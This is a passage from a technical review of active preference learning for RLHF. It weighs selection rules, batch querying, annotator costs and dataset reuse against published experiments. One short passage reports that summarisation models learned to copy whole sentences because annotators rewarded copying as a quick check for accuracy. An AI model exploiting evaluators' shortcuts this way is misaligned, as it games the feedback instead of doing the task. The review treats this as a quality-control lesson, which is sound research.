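Here a is the number of labels at which the win rate would be 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The projection holds only if the offline curve stays accurate up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. The projected saving is also sensitive to b. A saving that grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

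### Useful prompts and useful labels

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, tested a version of premise 1 that applies to prompts. For each prompt, they had the model write five responses and used a reward model to predict which would win in every pair. The preference variance is the average of

(p − 1/2)²

over all the pairs, where p is the predicted probability. It is zero if every pair is a predicted tie, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if every pair has a clear winner. Their example of a prompt with low variance is "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets much the same answer each time. "How to hack a computer?" has high variance because the responses range from refusals to harmful instructions.

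Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. If the constants are equal, a prompt with one-eighth of another's variance has half the upper limit. Prompts with very low variance can therefore produce only small updates, but prompts with high variance may also produce small ones.

They then trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, after a correction for response length:

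| Model and source of prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half always did best, beating the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. It also did best every time on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, but there the lowest half beat the random half in two of the four comparisons. So the choice of prompts matters, but much less than it would have to for premise 1 to yield a large saving.

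In another experiment, with a seemingly more impressive result, Llama scored 34.3 after training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, and 32.5 after training on all of them. Guo and colleagues did not train on a random 10%, so the result doesn't show whether the selection was good or the extra data added little. They also describe the labels as human, but an AI judge scored UltraFeedback's responses.

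The larger problem is that preference variance doesn't measure how much a label would reveal. It is highest when the reward model confidently predicts a winner in every pair, and if those predictions are right, the learner gains almost no information from the labels. The pairs may still be excellent training data, because the policy can learn to write more like the winner. A team with a reward model good enough to find such prompts could often use it to label the pairs too, as Guo and colleagues did in the experiments with half the prompts.

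In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, estimated the reward of every response with an epistemic neural network, and used a selection rule to pick two responses for an AI judge to compare. Their two new rules select pairs that plausibly have a large gap in quality. These rules did better than random choice and a rule that picks the most uncertain pair, and they matched or beat older methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

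One of Melikidze and colleagues' baselines needs no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's is better. They found this useful only for DPO, and it depends on having a suitable family of models. Still, it shows that a pair can be good for training even if asking an annotator to compare the two responses would reveal little. Researchers who measure only the final policy can easily confuse a pair's value for training with its value as a question.

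### Why the two results differ

Oh and colleagues' experiment differs from Asghari and colleagues' in almost every part of the design:

| | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Chosen online pairs against random online pairs | Chosen online pairs against random offline pairs |
| Selection rule | Undecided prompts, then the largest implicit reward gap | Largest variance across 100 networks |
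| Reward model | None, apart from the one implicit in the policy | Separate |
| Prompts | 10,000 per task, from one dataset | 200,000 on varied topics |

The baseline explains much of the apparent contradiction. Oh and colleagues' random method already learns from its own current responses, so it is closer to Asghari and colleagues' third algorithm than to their first. Both studies' findings about online data could be correct, and they would then conflict only on whether choosing pairs adds any further benefit.

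The remaining disagreement probably comes mostly from the uncertainty estimate. A large implicit gap usually means the policy is confident, whereas a large variance means the ensemble's members make conflicting predictions. Such estimates also vary in quality, and *RewardUQ* found that their accuracy and calibration depend mostly on the reward model's size and initialisation, and that most earlier work could have made better choices.

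A good estimate can still lead to uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan's *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows this with three responses, where A has a reward of 1 and B and C have a reward of 0. Some exploration methods favour responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a reference, here A. Their policy therefore favours B and C, and because they draw both responses from it, they end up comparing B with C, which reveals nothing about A. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays half a point short of the best for about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem because their rule scores the pair as a whole.

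The variety of prompts could matter in two ways. A broad collection gives the learner more to learn, so well-chosen questions can help more. A selection rule can also reduce that variety. Muldrew and colleagues' rule discards the prompts on which the policy is more certain, which narrows the training data, while Asghari and colleagues ask about every prompt and choose only among the responses. Oh and colleagues credit random sampling's success partly to its breadth.

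The separate reward model may make each label more useful. After every batch of labels, Asghari and colleagues also train the policy on 64 new prompts, using the reward model to score 16 responses to each. An informative label can therefore improve the policy's answers to many unlabelled prompts. In DPO, a label directly trains the policy only on its own pair. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, which did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online algorithm. They did not report whether choosing pairs by variance helps without a reward model, which would be the result most relevant to Oh and colleagues' findings.

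### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A test of premises 1 and 2 should change only which pairs the annotators see. The method that chooses pairs and the one that draws them at random would both start from the same model, learn from online data, and use the same prompts, number of candidate responses, reward model and training schedule. Asghari and colleagues' third and fourth algorithms come close to this, as do Melikidze and colleagues' comparisons of different rules on the same prompts, but neither study used human annotators.

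An experiment that varied both how pairs are chosen (randomly or by ensemble variance) and how the model is trained (with DPO or a separate reward model) would tell us more than repeating either study. If choosing by variance helped with both training methods, the selection rule would be mainly at fault in Oh and colleagues' experiment. If it helped only with a separate reward model, the training method would be the more likely explanation.

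The test would also need a third method that takes little compute, such as picking pairs at random but skipping near-duplicates like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." If this method saved as many labels as the ensemble did, premise 1 would hold, but the learner could get the benefit without estimating its own uncertainty.

A test of chosen against random comparisons should use labels from people, have different people judge the final responses, and check separately for lost abilities. The most useful measure is the number of labels each method needs to reach a given quality, because once the learning curve flattens, a small difference in win rate can correspond to many fewer labels. The test would also need more than three runs, since with a standard deviation of 0.03 in the win rate, detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per method.

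## What fully interactive querying assumes

Even if chosen comparisons beat random ones in a fair test, a learner could benefit only if it could ask its questions and have the answers in time, as premise 3 requires. Fully interactive querying is this premise without any restrictions. The phrase comes from Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, who use it for what earlier active methods assume and contrast it with the mixed setting. The assumption has four parts:

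1. Free choice: the learner may ask any question it can construct.
2. Prompt answers: each answer arrives before the learner chooses its next question.
3. Stable annotators: the same people stay available, and their preferences don't change.
4. No earlier data: the learner chose every comparison it has, so it has none from elsewhere to fit in.

A method can make some of these assumptions without making the others. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) describes active querying as a loop in which the learner asks a question, receives the answer, updates its estimate of the reward and asks again. Ijju claims that any active querying algorithm fits this description. The loop assumes prompt answers, but not that the learner can choose its queries freely. For comparisons, both trajectories come from a fixed dataset, and Ijju notes that the learner's progress then depends heavily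 on what the dataset contains.

Without free choice of queries, the learner may be unable to ask about part of the reward, as when every recorded driver keeps the same distance from other cars. In milder cases it can ask but learns little from each answer, because the information in an answer grows with the square of the feature difference. Suppose the person's weight on closeness is −2, and the recorded trajectories differ in closeness by at most 0.1 instead of 1. The learner then needs about 42 labels to learn as much about that weight as it would from one label on a pair that differs by 1. Language models avoid only part of this problem, because the learner can generate as many responses as it likes but can't request one with a particular feature difference.

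Without stable annotators, the learner combines labels from different people into one estimate. Suppose two people both care twice as much about closeness as about progress, but the second answers more consistently, so their weights on progress and closeness are (1, −2) and (4, −8). If the learner asks the first person only about progress and then, after a shift change, asks the second only about closeness, it estimates weights of (1, −8). A car using these weights would give closeness four times the relative importance that either person wants. If each person had answered half the questions of each kind, with every question changing one feature by 1, the estimated ratio would have been about 1.5, much nearer the true ratio of 2. Active learners are more prone to this error than passive ones because the kind of question they ask changes as they learn.

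People can also disagree about the trade-off itself. Biyik and colleagues had ten people compare simulated drives and told all of them to aim for safe and efficient driving. Eight had similar preferences. One of the other two preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and the other accepted some collisions as near misses if the car kept its speed.

Earlier data causes the least trouble for the selection rule. Most rules can account for old comparisons by starting from their information matrix instead of an empty one. A learner that ignores these comparisons will request labels for things they already cover. The old labels may be harder to use, since they often come from other people and concern responses that the current model would no longer produce.

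### Online, on-policy, active and adaptive

It is easy to confuse fully interactive querying with four other terms. A learner is active if it picks its queries with a selection rule, and adaptive if its picks depend on earlier answers. Responses are on-policy if the policy in training wrote them. Data is online if people label such responses while training continues. Real methods combine these in different ways:

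| Setting | Example | Online data | Active | Adaptive | Can choosing save labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trajectories built for each question | Sadigh and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online training on random pairs | Asghari and colleagues' plain online method | Yes | No | Only through the policy | No |
| Online training on chosen pairs | Asghari and colleagues' information-directed method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
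| Pairs chosen by design before any label | Han and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recorded trajectories with live labels | Shin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selection from data already labelled | Kveton and colleagues' offline version | No | Yes | No new answers | No, only computing |

Sadigh and colleagues' driving study comes closest to fully interactive querying, because the software generated a new pair of trajectories after each answer. Online training on random pairs also needs quick answers, even though the learner doesn't choose the pairs, because each label changes the policy that generates the next responses.

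Researchers also simulate live labelling with data that people have already labelled, as Ji and colleagues did with ADPO. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many labels a method saves, but every answer was available immediately, so the experiment can't show what happens when the learner has to wait.

### When answers have to come between questions

Some selection rules never use the answers. One such rule scores each pair by ψᵀV⁻¹ψ, where V is the sum of ψψᵀ over the pairs asked so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. V contains feature differences but no labels. Take three pairs with feature differences (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and let V start as the identity matrix:

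| Question | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (2, 1) | Score of (0, 2) | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | (2, 1) |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.83 | 3.33 | (0, 2) |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.77 | (2, 1) |

The learner can compute this table, and any number of further rows, before anyone has answered a question, so it could send annotators the whole list at once.

The information matrix M, unlike V, weights each pair by p(1 − p), so the learner needs earlier answers to compute it. If two pairs have equally large feature differences, in directions the learner knows equally well, a rule based on M picks the pair whose p, as estimated from the answers so far, is closer to 1/2. Different answers could have led it to pick the other pair. Han and colleagues cite Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), who showed that the best set of comparisons for a Bradley-Terry model can depend strongly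 on the unknown rewards.

Treating p(1 − p) as constant does little harm if no reward gap exceeds 1, but it can do a lot if some gaps are much larger. Earlier answers therefore help most with choosing the next question when people's choices are very predictable.

The extreme case is a person who never makes a mistake. Suppose this person's favourite speed for a robot arm is one of 1,024 settings, and comparing two neighbouring settings reveals on which side the favourite lies. A learner that gets each answer before choosing the next question can halve the range every time, so it needs 10 questions. If it has to send all its questions at once, it needs 1,023 to be sure of the answer. If it can wait for answers once, it needs 62. It uses 31 evenly spaced comparisons to narrow the range to 32 settings, then 31 more to find the favourite. With five rounds of questions, it needs 15 in total. Most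 of the benefit of prompt answers here comes from the first few waits.

Several of the rules for language models need answers between questions. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the predicted reward gap, and only labels can improve that prediction. Rules that use disagreement in an ensemble need labels to retrain the ensemble. If the reward model is a neural network that learns its own features, even ψ changes as labels come in.

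Das and colleagues' APO exists in both forms. The theoretical version uses M and refits the reward after every answer. The version they tested uses V, which takes less computation to update, and features that can be computed in advance, so its choices never depend on an answer. They note that the switch does not affect their guarantee. Their proof replaces every p(1 − p) with the smallest value it could take, so the guarantee is no stronger for a learner that uses the answers to choose its queries.

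The non-adaptive version did well in experiments by Das and colleagues. One used 5,000 pairs of film reviews, labelled by a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% chosen by APO beat one trained with the random 40% by 60 to 40. APO won by the same margin on chatbot dialogues, where both methods used 2,000 labels. The dialogue test favoured selection somewhat, because Das and colleagues had deliberately filled more than half the pool with near-ties, which they expected to hurt random sampling. Neither experiment compares the non-adaptive version with the adaptive one, so it is unclear how much waiting for answers would have helped.

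### Choosing a batch

Batch querying is a compromise between a complete list and one question at a time. The learner picks a batch of queries, sends them out together and updates its estimate when all the answers are in. Han and colleagues report that teams often assemble preference data this way because coordinating annotators is expensive. Several annotators can work on a batch at once, provided they have roughly the same preferences.

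Choosing the highest-scoring queries can fill a batch with redundant ones, because each score measures what a query is worth on its own. In the earlier example, pair B split the four equally plausible reward models two against two, and its answer was worth 0.53 bits. If the pool contains a near-copy of B on which the models make the same predictions, the copy also scores 0.53 bits, but the two answers together are worth only 0.74, so the second adds 0.21. Pair E has the same score but splits the models differently, and B and E together are worth 1.06 bits. The copy adds 0.21 bits only if the person answers it afresh. If they just repeat their first answer, it adds nothing.

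In a large pool, the best query usually has many near-copies with nearly the same score, so the top ten queries can all be versions of the same question.

The version of APO that Das and colleagues tested can fill a batch with near-copies of the same question, because it updates V only at the end of each batch. On their problem with one odd prompt among 10,000, a first batch of ten would almost certainly consist of ten equivalent questions, and the odd prompt would come eleventh instead of second. This can be fixed without any extra labels. Since V doesn't contain the answers, the software can update it after each pick, which lowers the score of any near-copy of a pair already in the batch.

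Mutual information has no equally simple remedy, because the learner's belief about the reward changes only when answers arrive. The exact method would score whole batches by their joint information, but 200 candidate queries form about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten. Biyik and colleagues therefore approximate this method with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets whose members differ.

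They give each query i a score q_i, its mutual information, and measure the similarity of two queries by

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. S_ij is 1 for queries with identical feature differences and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The software puts the products q_i S_ij q_j into a matrix, and the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to it. For a set of two queries, this is

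q_i² q_j² (1 − S_ij²)

If two queries both score 0.5 and lie 0.2σ apart, the determinant is 0.0025. Replacing the second with a query that scores only 0.4 but lies 2σ from the first raises the determinant to 0.039, so the process favours the more varied set by a factor of 16. The designer can adjust the weight of the scores relative to variety.

Finding the most probable set exactly is also intractable, so the software builds a set one query at a time. It generates 500,000 random queries, keeps the 200 with the most mutual information, and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the determinant until the set has ten. People answer these ten queries, the learner updates its belief, and the process starts again.

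Biyik and colleagues compared this method with several simpler ones. One takes the ten highest-scoring queries. Another groups the 200 queries into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each. A third, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and discards the one with the lower score, until ten remain. The tests covered five simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object and landing a spacecraft, with 100 random reward functions each. The determinantal process learned the weights best on four of the tasks, and successive elimination did best on the spacecraft task. Taking the highest-scoring queries was the worst method overall.

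They also measured computing time. The batch methods took between 2.85 and 3.70 seconds per query. Choosing one query at a time took 36 seconds per query on the driving task and 146 on a swimming task, and was too slow to run on a robot arm. At these rates, 60 queries would take about three to four minutes with the batch methods, and between 36 minutes and nearly two and a half hours when chosen one at a time. Over the first four minutes of computing time, the determinantal process learned better than both random queries and one-at-a-time selection.

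These times overstate the benefit of batching because the one-at-a-time method built new trajectories for every question, while the batch methods searched a ready-made pool. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that one-at-a-time selection would still be slower with the same pool, since it has to update its belief and rescore the queries after every answer. The difference in method also affected accuracy. One-at-a-time selection learned poorly on the lander and the tossing task because its search for new trajectories failed there, not because it waited for answers. The simulated users also made no mistakes. The results are good evidence that a batch needs variety, but they don't show how many more labels batch selection requires than choosing queries one at a time from the same pool.

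In a test of different batch sizes on the driving task, larger batches took less time per query but needed more queries, as expected. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them over time, because the learner learns most from the earliest answers.

The ten people in the user study each answered 150 questions on driving and 150 on tossing, in batches of ten. The researchers judged that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. The software filled the batches by successive elimination and scored queries by volume removal, so the study didn't test the determinantal process. It also didn't include random questions for comparison. The study does show that the learner can handle noisy human answers that arrive ten at a time.

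### Whether earlier methods assume all four parts

Liu and colleagues write that active learning approaches "assume fully interactive querying", citing six works. Two of the six describe methods that don't query people for preferences. *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization* (Char, Chung and colleagues, 2019) is about choosing which situations and actions to test. *Near-optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) is about choosing which states and actions to query in a simulator. A simulator is always available, so these methods can assume that each query gets a prompt answer and uses few resources.

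*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), another of the six, covers a field whose methods don't all make the same assumption about querying. According to Ji and colleagues, some active learners select a batch from a pool at each step, while others take examples as they arrive and decide only whether to request a label.

The remaining three are about preference queries. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Das and colleagues (2023) choose the prompt and one response but draw the other response at random, so in practice the learner uses only part of its freedom to choose queries. Das and colleagues object that the chosen response will almost always beat a random one, so the learner gains little information from the label.

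The other two works each contain a theoretical algorithm and a practical one. All four algorithms assume that one fixed set of preferences produced the labels, but they differ on the other parts. The last row gives Liu and colleagues' own method for new questions:

| Algorithm | Free choice | Prompt answers | No earlier comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, theory | Any pair from a given set of prompts and responses | Needed after each question | Yes |
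| Das and colleagues, tested version | Any pair from a given pool | Not needed for choosing | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues, theory | No, prompts arrive at random and the learner decides whether to ask | Needed after each question | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues, ADPO | No, whole pairs arrive and the learner decides whether to ask | Needed after each batch | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Any pair of responses to any available prompt | Not needed for choosing | No |

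The claim is too broad as a description of these works. Das and colleagues' theoretical algorithm comes closest to fully interactive querying, but even it chooses from a given set, and Ji and colleagues' learner can't construct its own questions. The claim is right about the part that matters most to Liu and colleagues' argument, since all four algorithms start without preference labels and have no step for including earlier ones. This is more a gap in what the researchers studied than a limit of the rules they used. For example, the tested version of APO could start from an old dataset's V without any other change to how it chooses pairs.

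Liu and colleagues do almost exactly that. Their rule also scores pairs by feature differences alone, and V starts with the comparisons already collected. They refit the reward after every new answer, but they use the refitted estimates only in a final average, so they could compute all of the estimates at the end. Their method therefore doesn't need answers to arrive promptly, although they present it as a series of rounds.

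The method relies on the learner being free to choose its queries. One of the main results describes how quickly new labels add information about the least-known direction of the reward, and it assumes that the available feature differences include every direction and every length up to 1. A pool of real responses is unlikely to satisfy this. The method also needs one person with stable preferences to answer every new question, and in the experiments the learner asked 500.

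## What it costs to keep people answering

Premise 4 claims that choosing queries actively saves enough labels to justify the expense. Whether it does depends on four things: what annotators are paid for their time, how long they take to answer, how much computing is needed to choose the queries, and how much engineering and quality control a live system needs.

### The price of a label

Christiano and colleagues' labels on short video clips cost less than a cent each at the US minimum wage. Text takes longer to judge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a test of active learning for detecting hate speech on TikTok, annotators earned £9 an hour and took about 26 paid hours to label 5,000 comments, or 19 seconds per comment. Including the recruitment platform's fee, which added a third to the wages, each label cost 8.3 cents. These annotators judged single comments rather than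 comparing them.

Chatbot responses cost more to judge. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, dividing the $60,000 or more that Anthropic spent on crowdworkers for a 2022 dataset by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The estimate covers only wages, but it may still be high for a single comparison, because each sample is a whole conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about four comparisons per conversation in a similar dataset. At that rate, one comparison would cost 33 to 38 cents.

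AI judges are far cheaper than people. Banerjee and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model generate roughly 105,000 conversations, each with two candidate responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model vote 32 times on every pair. This cost 1.0 cents per pair in total, and 1.9 cents per pair for a second dataset of summaries. A single vote cost 0.03 to 0.06 cents. Generating the conversations cost only $16 of the $1,068 spent on the first dataset, so responses are cheap even compared with AI labels.

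In the hate speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool of 25,974 comments for $28, while 530 human labels for active learning, covering about 2% of the pool, cost $44.

It is less clear whether AI labels can replace human ones. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that $200 to $400 of AI-labelled data was enough for high win rates. On helpfulness, human data beat the best AI-labelled data only at a budget of $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data did worse at every budget tested. But an AI judge also computed the win rates, and the two kinds of data differed in their prompts and responses, not just their labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that an AI judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the model learns, and that many systems keep some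 human supervision for this reason.

### Collecting labels while a model trains

Fully interactive querying is hard to combine with a large workforce because the learner waits for each answer before choosing the next question, so only one person can work at a time. If a comparison takes one minute, 20,000 comparisons take 333 hours this way, while twenty annotators working in parallel could answer them in about 17 hours.

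OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories and summarise text, with people picking the best of four responses. Training paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, and the software kept at least 1,000 questions queued so that annotators would not run out of work. The team did not use a rule to select questions, but if it had, the software would have chosen each one without knowing the answers to about 1,000 earlier ones.

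People preferred the summarisation model trained on online data to the one trained on fixed data about 65% of the time, but online data made no clear difference on the story tasks. Ziegler and colleagues nonetheless decided against continuous collection. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training stopped the whole process, and they often had to take part of the system offline temporarily to fix it. Quality control was also slow, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless annotator's answers by the time they identified that person.

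The summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people, probably because some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say they missed the problem because online data collection had made quality control harder.

The label count also understates the human work. Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, mixed in test questions with known answers and discarded data from people who did badly. On a short training run, this quality control could easily take more human effort than the labels themselves. To measure agreement, 5% of the questions went to five people each, which adds 20% to the number of answers. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches in future, and noted that existing methods of batch active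 learning would suit this approach.

For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic worked in roughly weekly rounds. In each round, they had crowdworkers compare the current model's responses, then trained a new model on the old and new labels together. This produced 22,000 comparisons. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a model trained partly on these newer comparisons to one trained only on the earliest data. The test supports collecting data online but not active selection, because no selection rule chose the pairs.

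Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of the data, so losing a few of them could have changed the pace of collection and the preferences the model learned. For part of the project, the software usually generated 16 candidates for each response and used a reward model to pick the best. Crowdworkers pointed out that this slowed the conversations, and Anthropic raised their pay. A selection rule that generates many candidates while someone waits would also slow the work and raise its cost.

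These accounts are several years old, and both companies' tools have surely changed, but the basic difficulty remained in 2025. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published that year, listed two main challenges with preference data: the cost and operational complexity of collecting it, and the need to collect it on the current model's own responses. In Asghari and colleagues' online method, twenty people taking a minute per comparison would need only about three minutes to supply the 64 labels collected between updates. But the annotator was simulated, so the team didn't have to keep anyone busy during the updates.

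### When choosing pays for itself

Suppose a team needs N labels if it draws pairs at random, and choosing them saves S labels. Choosing pays for itself if

S × c > (N − S) × k + F

where c is the price of a label, k is the extra computing per chosen label, and F is the fixed cost of engineering and delay.

All the prices in this example are invented. A human label costs $1, including quality control, and an AI label costs 1 cent. Choosing takes 5 cents of computing per label. A live loop costs $6,000 to build, and waiting for ten rounds of human answers delays the project by five days at $400 a day. The table shows how many labels choosing must save if random selection would need 20,000:

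| Costs of choosing | Human labels at $1 | AI labels at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 952 (5%) | 16,667 (83%) |
| Computing and engineering | 6,667 (33%) | Impossible |
| Computing, engineering and delay | 8,571 (43%) | Impossible |

With AI labels, the whole set costs $200, so no saving can repay $6,000 of engineering. Even if computing is the only cost, choosing what to label has to reduce the number of labels sixfold to break even, about the largest reduction that Melikidze and colleagues reported. The 20-fold longer training cycle in Oh and colleagues' experiment is also harder to justify with AI labels. It adds 172 seconds, which would cost about 10 cents on one GPU rented at $2 an hour, the price of ten AI labels but only a tenth of the price of a human one.

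With human labels, whether a live loop pays for itself depends heavily on the price per label and the number needed. At 35 cents each, the 20,000 labels cost $7,000, less than the $8,000 of engineering and delay, so the loop can't pay for itself. The same is true of a project that needs only 5,000 labels at $1 each. But if specialists charge $20 per comparison, saving 411 of those 5,000 labels is enough. Active querying therefore makes the most sense for projects that need expensive experts or a great many ordinary labels.

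The fixed costs also don't always count against choosing which pairs to label. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says weekly model updates were typical of Anthropic's early work and of Meta's Llama 2. A laboratory that already works this way has built the loop and accepted the delay to get online data, so the savings from choosing only have to cover the computing and a little extra software. The same is true of a team that chooses all its pairs before the first answer, as Han and colleagues propose. Both are close to the first row of the table, where saving 5% of the human labels is enough.

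People may take longer to answer chosen comparisons than random ones, but the example assumes they take the same time. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, point out that cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If chosen comparisons take 50% longer, the learner has to cut the number of labels by more than a third to save annotators any time.

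### Whom to ask

Annotators differ in skill and price, so a learner that chooses its questions could also choose who answers them. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each annotator a consistency β, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators with a higher β make fewer mistakes.

An annotator who occasionally makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. If an annotator always picks the better option, the learner finds out which option is better but not by how much. Occasional choices of the worse option show that the gap is small.

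The information matrix shows when this matters. An answer's information about the size of the gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance that this person picks the better option. The table compares a casual annotator with a β of 1 and a careful one with a β of 8:

| Reward gap | Casual annotator | Careful annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 8.9 |

On the larger gap, the casual annotator's answer is nine times as informative as the careful annotator's, because the careful annotator's answer is almost certain in advance. On the smaller gap, the careful annotator's is 36 times as informative. Careful annotators are therefore better value for close calls, even if they charge five times as much. Active learners often ask about close calls, so they may need more expensive annotators than random selection does.

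Barnett and colleagues draw the questions at random and choose only the annotator. The learner calculates the expected error in its belief about the reward after each person's answer, and picks the person for whom that error is lowest. They report that this works better than always asking the most consistent person. Their rule doesn't include price, though a designer could divide the expected improvement by what each person charges.

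The method assumes that all annotators have the same preferences and that each one's consistency is known in advance. In practice, a team has to estimate consistency with test questions like those in Scale AI's system. Inconsistent annotators also lose their advantage if the goal is only to learn which option is better.

### When another model inherits the data

People often keep using a labelled dataset after replacing the model it was collected for. An active learner picks comparisons that are informative for the current model, but they may be less informative for a later one. Random comparisons avoid this problem because their selection doesn't depend on any model's uncertainty.

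In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested whether training data chosen by one model helps another, using ordinary labelling tasks rather than preferences. For text classification, they used three types of model, four datasets and two amounts of data. Models trained on data they had chosen themselves, based on the uncertainty of their predictions, did better than models trained on random data in 17 of 24 cases. Models trained on data chosen by a different type of model did better in 20 of 48 cases and worse in 27. Many of these differences were under one percentage point. In a second task, finding names in text, models trained on data chosen by another model never did worse than those trained on random data.

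Those models are old, and later results are more encouraging. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with three pretrained language models, which resemble one another more than Lowell and colleagues' models did. Of 72 transfers, 40 were significantly better than random data, 15 were not clearly different and 17 were significantly worse. The counts were 56, 11 and 5 when the comparison left out the period before the learner had collected 500 more labels.

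Eleven of the 17 harmful transfers came from choosing the most uncertain examples, while only two came from a rule that combined uncertainty with variety. Jelenić and colleagues found that data transferred better when the two models would have picked similar examples in a similar order.

Neither study used preference comparisons, where the risk may be greater because the features usually come from the language model itself. A new model has a new φ, so pairs that covered every direction for the old model may leave gaps for the new one. Suppose the team bought 10,000 chosen labels instead of 20,000 random ones. If the chosen labels are no more useful than random ones for training the next model, the team has half as much data for that model, which offsets part of the saving on the first. Random comparisons can also become less useful when the model changes.

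### Annotators who never tire

Most experiments on choosing comparisons use simulated annotators because human labels are expensive. Each selection rule leads to different comparisons, so each needs its own labels. Testing one rule against random selection takes 160,000 labels if each method gets 16 runs of 5,000 labels. At the invented prices above, those labels would cost $160,000 from people and $1,600 from an AI judge. Margatina and Aletras call such live experiments prohibitive for academic research.

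Simulated annotators can make mistakes, as those in *B-Pref* do, but they don't slow down after three hours, end their shifts or change their standards as the model improves. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, annotators adjusted their standards to what the current policy produced. Comparisons should be less affected by this. Bai and colleagues warn that their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which makes it harder to judge how much the online training helped. Similarly, a surprising answer may mean that an active learner's reward model is wrong, or only that a different annotator has started a shift.

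AI judges can also be more consistent than people. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the labelling judge's votes matched its own majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries. Two of the researchers, labelling 50 comparisons per task, agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a learner tested with an AI judge gets less noisy labels than it would from people. Repeated votes also can't correct a consistent bias in the judge, such as one towards long answers.

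Making simulated annotators more realistic requires data on real ones, and researchers often don't publish it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures for agreement between annotators in their methodology sections.

Margatina and Aletras argue that simulations on existing datasets may also understate what active learning can do. One plausible reason is that published datasets have usually been cleaned, so a selection rule has fewer useless examples to avoid.

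A team on a real project can't easily tell whether its selection rule saved anything, because it collects its labels only once. To find out, it would also have to buy labels for enough randomly chosen examples to make a comparison, and Lowell and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of choosing which examples to label.

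## Adding queries to comparisons already collected

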